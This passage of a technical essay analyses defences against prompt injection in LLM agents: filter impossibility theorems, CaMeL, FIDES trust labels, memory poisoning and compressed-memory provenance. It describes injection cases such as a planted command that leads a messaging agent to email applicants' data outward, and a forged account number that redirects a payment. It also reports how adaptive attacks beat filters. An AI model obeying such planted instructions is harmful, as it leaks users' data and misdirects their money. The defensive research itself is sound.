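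### Why a filter can't guarantee safety in general

A broader guarantee would be that a filter catches every harmful input. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this guarantee cannot hold for all models if the filter is much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

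The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that take little time to create but a fixed, longer time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The proof also assumes that the filter is faster than the model and can't use the model's internals when it checks a prompt. A faster filter is a realistic assumption because operators use small filters to save money, and an operator with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could replace the model with it.

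The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Ball and colleagues construct a model for which filtering fails and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They don't show that filtering fails for any model in use. The theorem shows only that external filters can't make some possible models safe, which is weaker than their conclusion that external filters can't make a model safe. An operator who wants a guarantee would have to rely on some fact about the particular model.

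The theorem still applies to a filter that reads compressed vectors if the compressor and filter together are much faster than the model. A compressor like ICAE's, which is about as large as the main model, may be too slow for the theorem to apply, but running it would also use up much of the compute that a small filter saves.

Output filters face a similar limit. Ball and colleagues prove that harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even for a filter that runs longer than the model. This result needs a stronger assumption, because they construct the measure of harm as well as the model. It applies only when harm is hard to recognise, such as in a long business plan with a hidden effect.

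Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that filtering by meaning has limits, for three reasons. One is Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but judging what a program does is also difficult in practice.

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument concerns transformations that the recipient can undo, such as encryption. If a filter must treat a transformed text as forbidden whenever the original is forbidden, and doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse, it has to forbid everything or nothing. This assumes a model that can apply any transformation the user describes. Soft compression is a practical example, although it is only approximately reversible. An operator who receives soft tokens without the matching decoder faces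 the same problem as the filter.

The third argument is that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. This works even if a classifier can recognise what each message means. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of expecting a classifier to solve it.

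A newer result applies more directly to vectors. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study defences that rewrite an input before the model receives it. They proved that such a defence can't have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar inputs get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe input unchanged.
- It makes every input safe.

The toy model from the start shows why. Its probability of deletion depends on one coordinate, $y$. Suppose inputs with $y<0.5$ are safe, and the defence doesn't change them. It leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, and because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't in the safe region.

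The basic theorem guarantees only one borderline failure, which may not matter much in practice. Clearly unsafe inputs get through only if the danger rises faster near the border than the defence can reduce it. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that even if a defence slightly changes the scores of safe inputs, some borderline input remains close to the threshold. Repairs such as Memory Steering and HandoffGuard are continuous changes to vectors, so results like these suggest they can't be perfect without affecting some harmless inputs.

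The main theorem assumes that the space of inputs is connected, meaning that one can move from any input to any other without a jump. Freely chosen vectors meet this condition. The theorem doesn't apply if an operator accepts only text, because separate texts don't form a connected space. It also doesn't apply if the operator blocks suspicious inputs outright.

### Restricting what untrusted content can cause

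The designs with the broadest guarantees limit what an attack can do once it reaches a model, rather than trying to recognise it. The software developer Simon Willison proposed one such design, the dual-LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model with no access to tools reads the untrusted content, and a privileged model that never sees that content plans the work and calls the tools.

CaMeL builds on this pattern. Its privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. The quarantined model fills in values as the program runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted content can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

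Suppose a user asks an agent to read a rent notice and pay the amount due. The program might read the notice, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and make one payment. An instruction in the notice to email the user's files to a stranger has no effect, because the program contains no such step. A false account number could still redirect the payment. To prevent this, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and can apply a policy, such as refusing to pay an account number that comes only from an untrusted file.

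Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a related system that attaches a label to every piece of data. In the simplest version the label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything derived from several sources gets the least trusted of their labels:

$$T\sqcup T=T,\qquad T\sqcup U=U,\qquad U\sqcup U=U.$$

The software then allows an important action only if its label is T. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies, because it hides untrusted data in variables, which keeps the main conversation trusted.

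These guarantees have gaps. The agent can report a false statement from a web page, since giving an answer usually doesn't count as an important action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the protection covers only what the system tracks. For example, if untrusted data causes the program to skip a change to a variable, CaMeL doesn't label that variable as untrusted, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the data.

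### When trusted and untrusted text share the same vectors

Now suppose a system compresses the user's request $u$ and a web page $w$ together into 128 vectors. Each vector may depend on both texts, so the label rule gives

$$\text{label}\big(C(u,w)\big)=T\sqcup U=U$$

for all 128. If the operator enforces the rule, the agent can't take any important action based on this memory, including the one the user asked for. If the operator labels the memory as trusted, the page's author gains the user's authority. CaMeL has the same difficulty. Its privileged model needs the request but mustn't see the page, and there is no longer a way to give it one without the other.

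*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that even with ordinary text, an agent's context can quickly become too restricted once labels pass through a model. Software can still hide an untrusted text message from the planner, but this relies on boundaries between messages, which a jointly compressed memory doesn't have.

A classifier might try to work out afterwards which parts of the memory came from the user. Fei and colleagues proved a limit on any system that has to judge who wrote something from the text alone. Let $p_{\text{real}}$ be the probability that the system accepts a value from a genuine record, and $p_{\text{forged}}$ the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

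$$p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{forged}}\le \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{real}},P_{\text{forged}}),$$

where $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{forged}}$ are the probability distributions of the texts in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and a system accepts 95% of genuine rent notices, it has to accept at least 85% of forged ones.

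Compression can't make attacks easier to distinguish from legitimate inputs, because a text filter could always run the compressor itself. It can't increase the distance between the two distributions, and lossy compression may reduce it. Information about who wrote each part of the input has to come from outside the content.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for memory stored as text. When an agent rewrites a web page as its own note, the note can look harmless and lose its link to the page. Louck used a program to check every state of a small model of agent memory, with three memory slots and up to two sessions. Defences that judged a note by its content or by the recorded history of how it was made failed in some states. A defence that labelled each item with its origin when it was written, and passed that label on to everything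 derived from it, was safe in all 3,270 reachable states.

In tests with eight models, such rewriting attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences but never against Louck's. An untrusted value can still lead to an action if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action. The guarantee assumes that the system identifies each source correctly, which is easier for a user's message than for a tool that returns other people's text. Even correctly labelled content may be harmful. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) stresses that an untrusted memory may be accurate and a trusted one wrong.

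### Compressing each source separately

The alternative is to compress the request and the page into separate blocks,

$$Z_u=C(u),\qquad Z_w=C(w),$$

and keep each block's label outside the vectors, where no text can change it. The coding agents that resisted Dabirsiaghi's false approvals stored the speaker in a similar way.

Separate blocks would let a privileged model plan from $Z_u$ while a quarantined model reads $Z_w$. They would also let an operator remove a page that turns out to be malicious and rerun the agent without it. In a joint memory, removing the page requires recompressing everything else from the original text.

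The trusted block must not depend on untrusted text. A request that comes before the page is unaffected by it, but if the user writes a second message after the agent has read the page, the operator would have to recompute that message's keys and values without the page. It is less of a problem for the compressed page to depend on the request. A compressor can read the request to decide what to keep from the page, as SeleCom does, provided the result is still labeled untrusted.

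Separate compression isn't enough. If one model attends to both blocks and then chooses an action, the action depends on the page and is labeled U. The planner has to work without $Z_w$ and receive only limited results from the quarantined model. FIDES can restrict such a result to yes or no, so the page's author influences at most one bit. Returning a soft token of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers instead would raise the limit to 65,536 bits, which is almost no restriction.

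Nobody seems to have tested CaMeL or FIDES with compressed memory. Baser and colleagues observe that no published mapper can attach a converted segment to an existing cache, which suggests that separate handling isn't ready for transfers between models. The closest working system is Fei and colleagues' defence for agents that summarise their context. The software authenticates each user message when it arrives and keeps a word-for-word copy outside the summary. The agent reads the summary, but the program that sets the agent's permissions reads only those copies. If any message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions.

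Fei and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can make this defence block the agent but can't shape the permissions it grants. In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs, no attacker's action succeeded, and the defence also withstood eight attacks designed against it. The defence doesn't help when the user leaves a detail to a document, as in "pay the account on the notice", so the system would need to authenticate the document's sender. Keeping the user's words as text probably sacrifices little compression in most systems, because web pages and tool outputs tend to be much longer than requests.

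The separation also has to continue when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first agent put database text containing a planted command into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address, even though every agent had followed its own rules.

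Their fix sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was smaller for the strongest models. Latent handoffs, as in Zou and colleagues' system, pass on one KV cache that contains both instructions and data, so they would need a similar separation.

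### Does practical security need a proof?

Many operators could reasonably decide that they don't need a guarantee. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares defences on newly generated attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which has no comparable guarantee, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. For an assistant that sorts newsletters, PromptArmor looks like the better choice. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had only 40 cases, in which case CaMeL stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor.

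A measured attack success rate describes the attacks in the test, while a real attacker can adapt and try again. If each attempt independently has a 7.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 79% of the time. At 2.5%, the figure is still 40%, so a low success rate alone isn't enough against a persistent attacker.

Adapting an attack to the defence can matter even more than repeating it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues on defences that rely on how a model handles text. Attacks on these defences almost never succeeded at first, but succeeded over 90% of the time once the attacker adapted. In the paper's own test, a defence that restricted actions allowed 4.2% of ordinary attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones. This result is preliminary (n = 3) but makes sense, because better wording doesn't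 change which actions the software permits.

A guarantee is therefore most justified where one successful attack could do serious harm and software can check the action, as with payments, file deletions or messages to outsiders. An operator can restrict those actions and use ordinary filters for everything else, which should keep the agent more useful than restricting everything it does. An assistant that only answers questions gains little from such restrictions, so its operator has to rely on measured detection rates.
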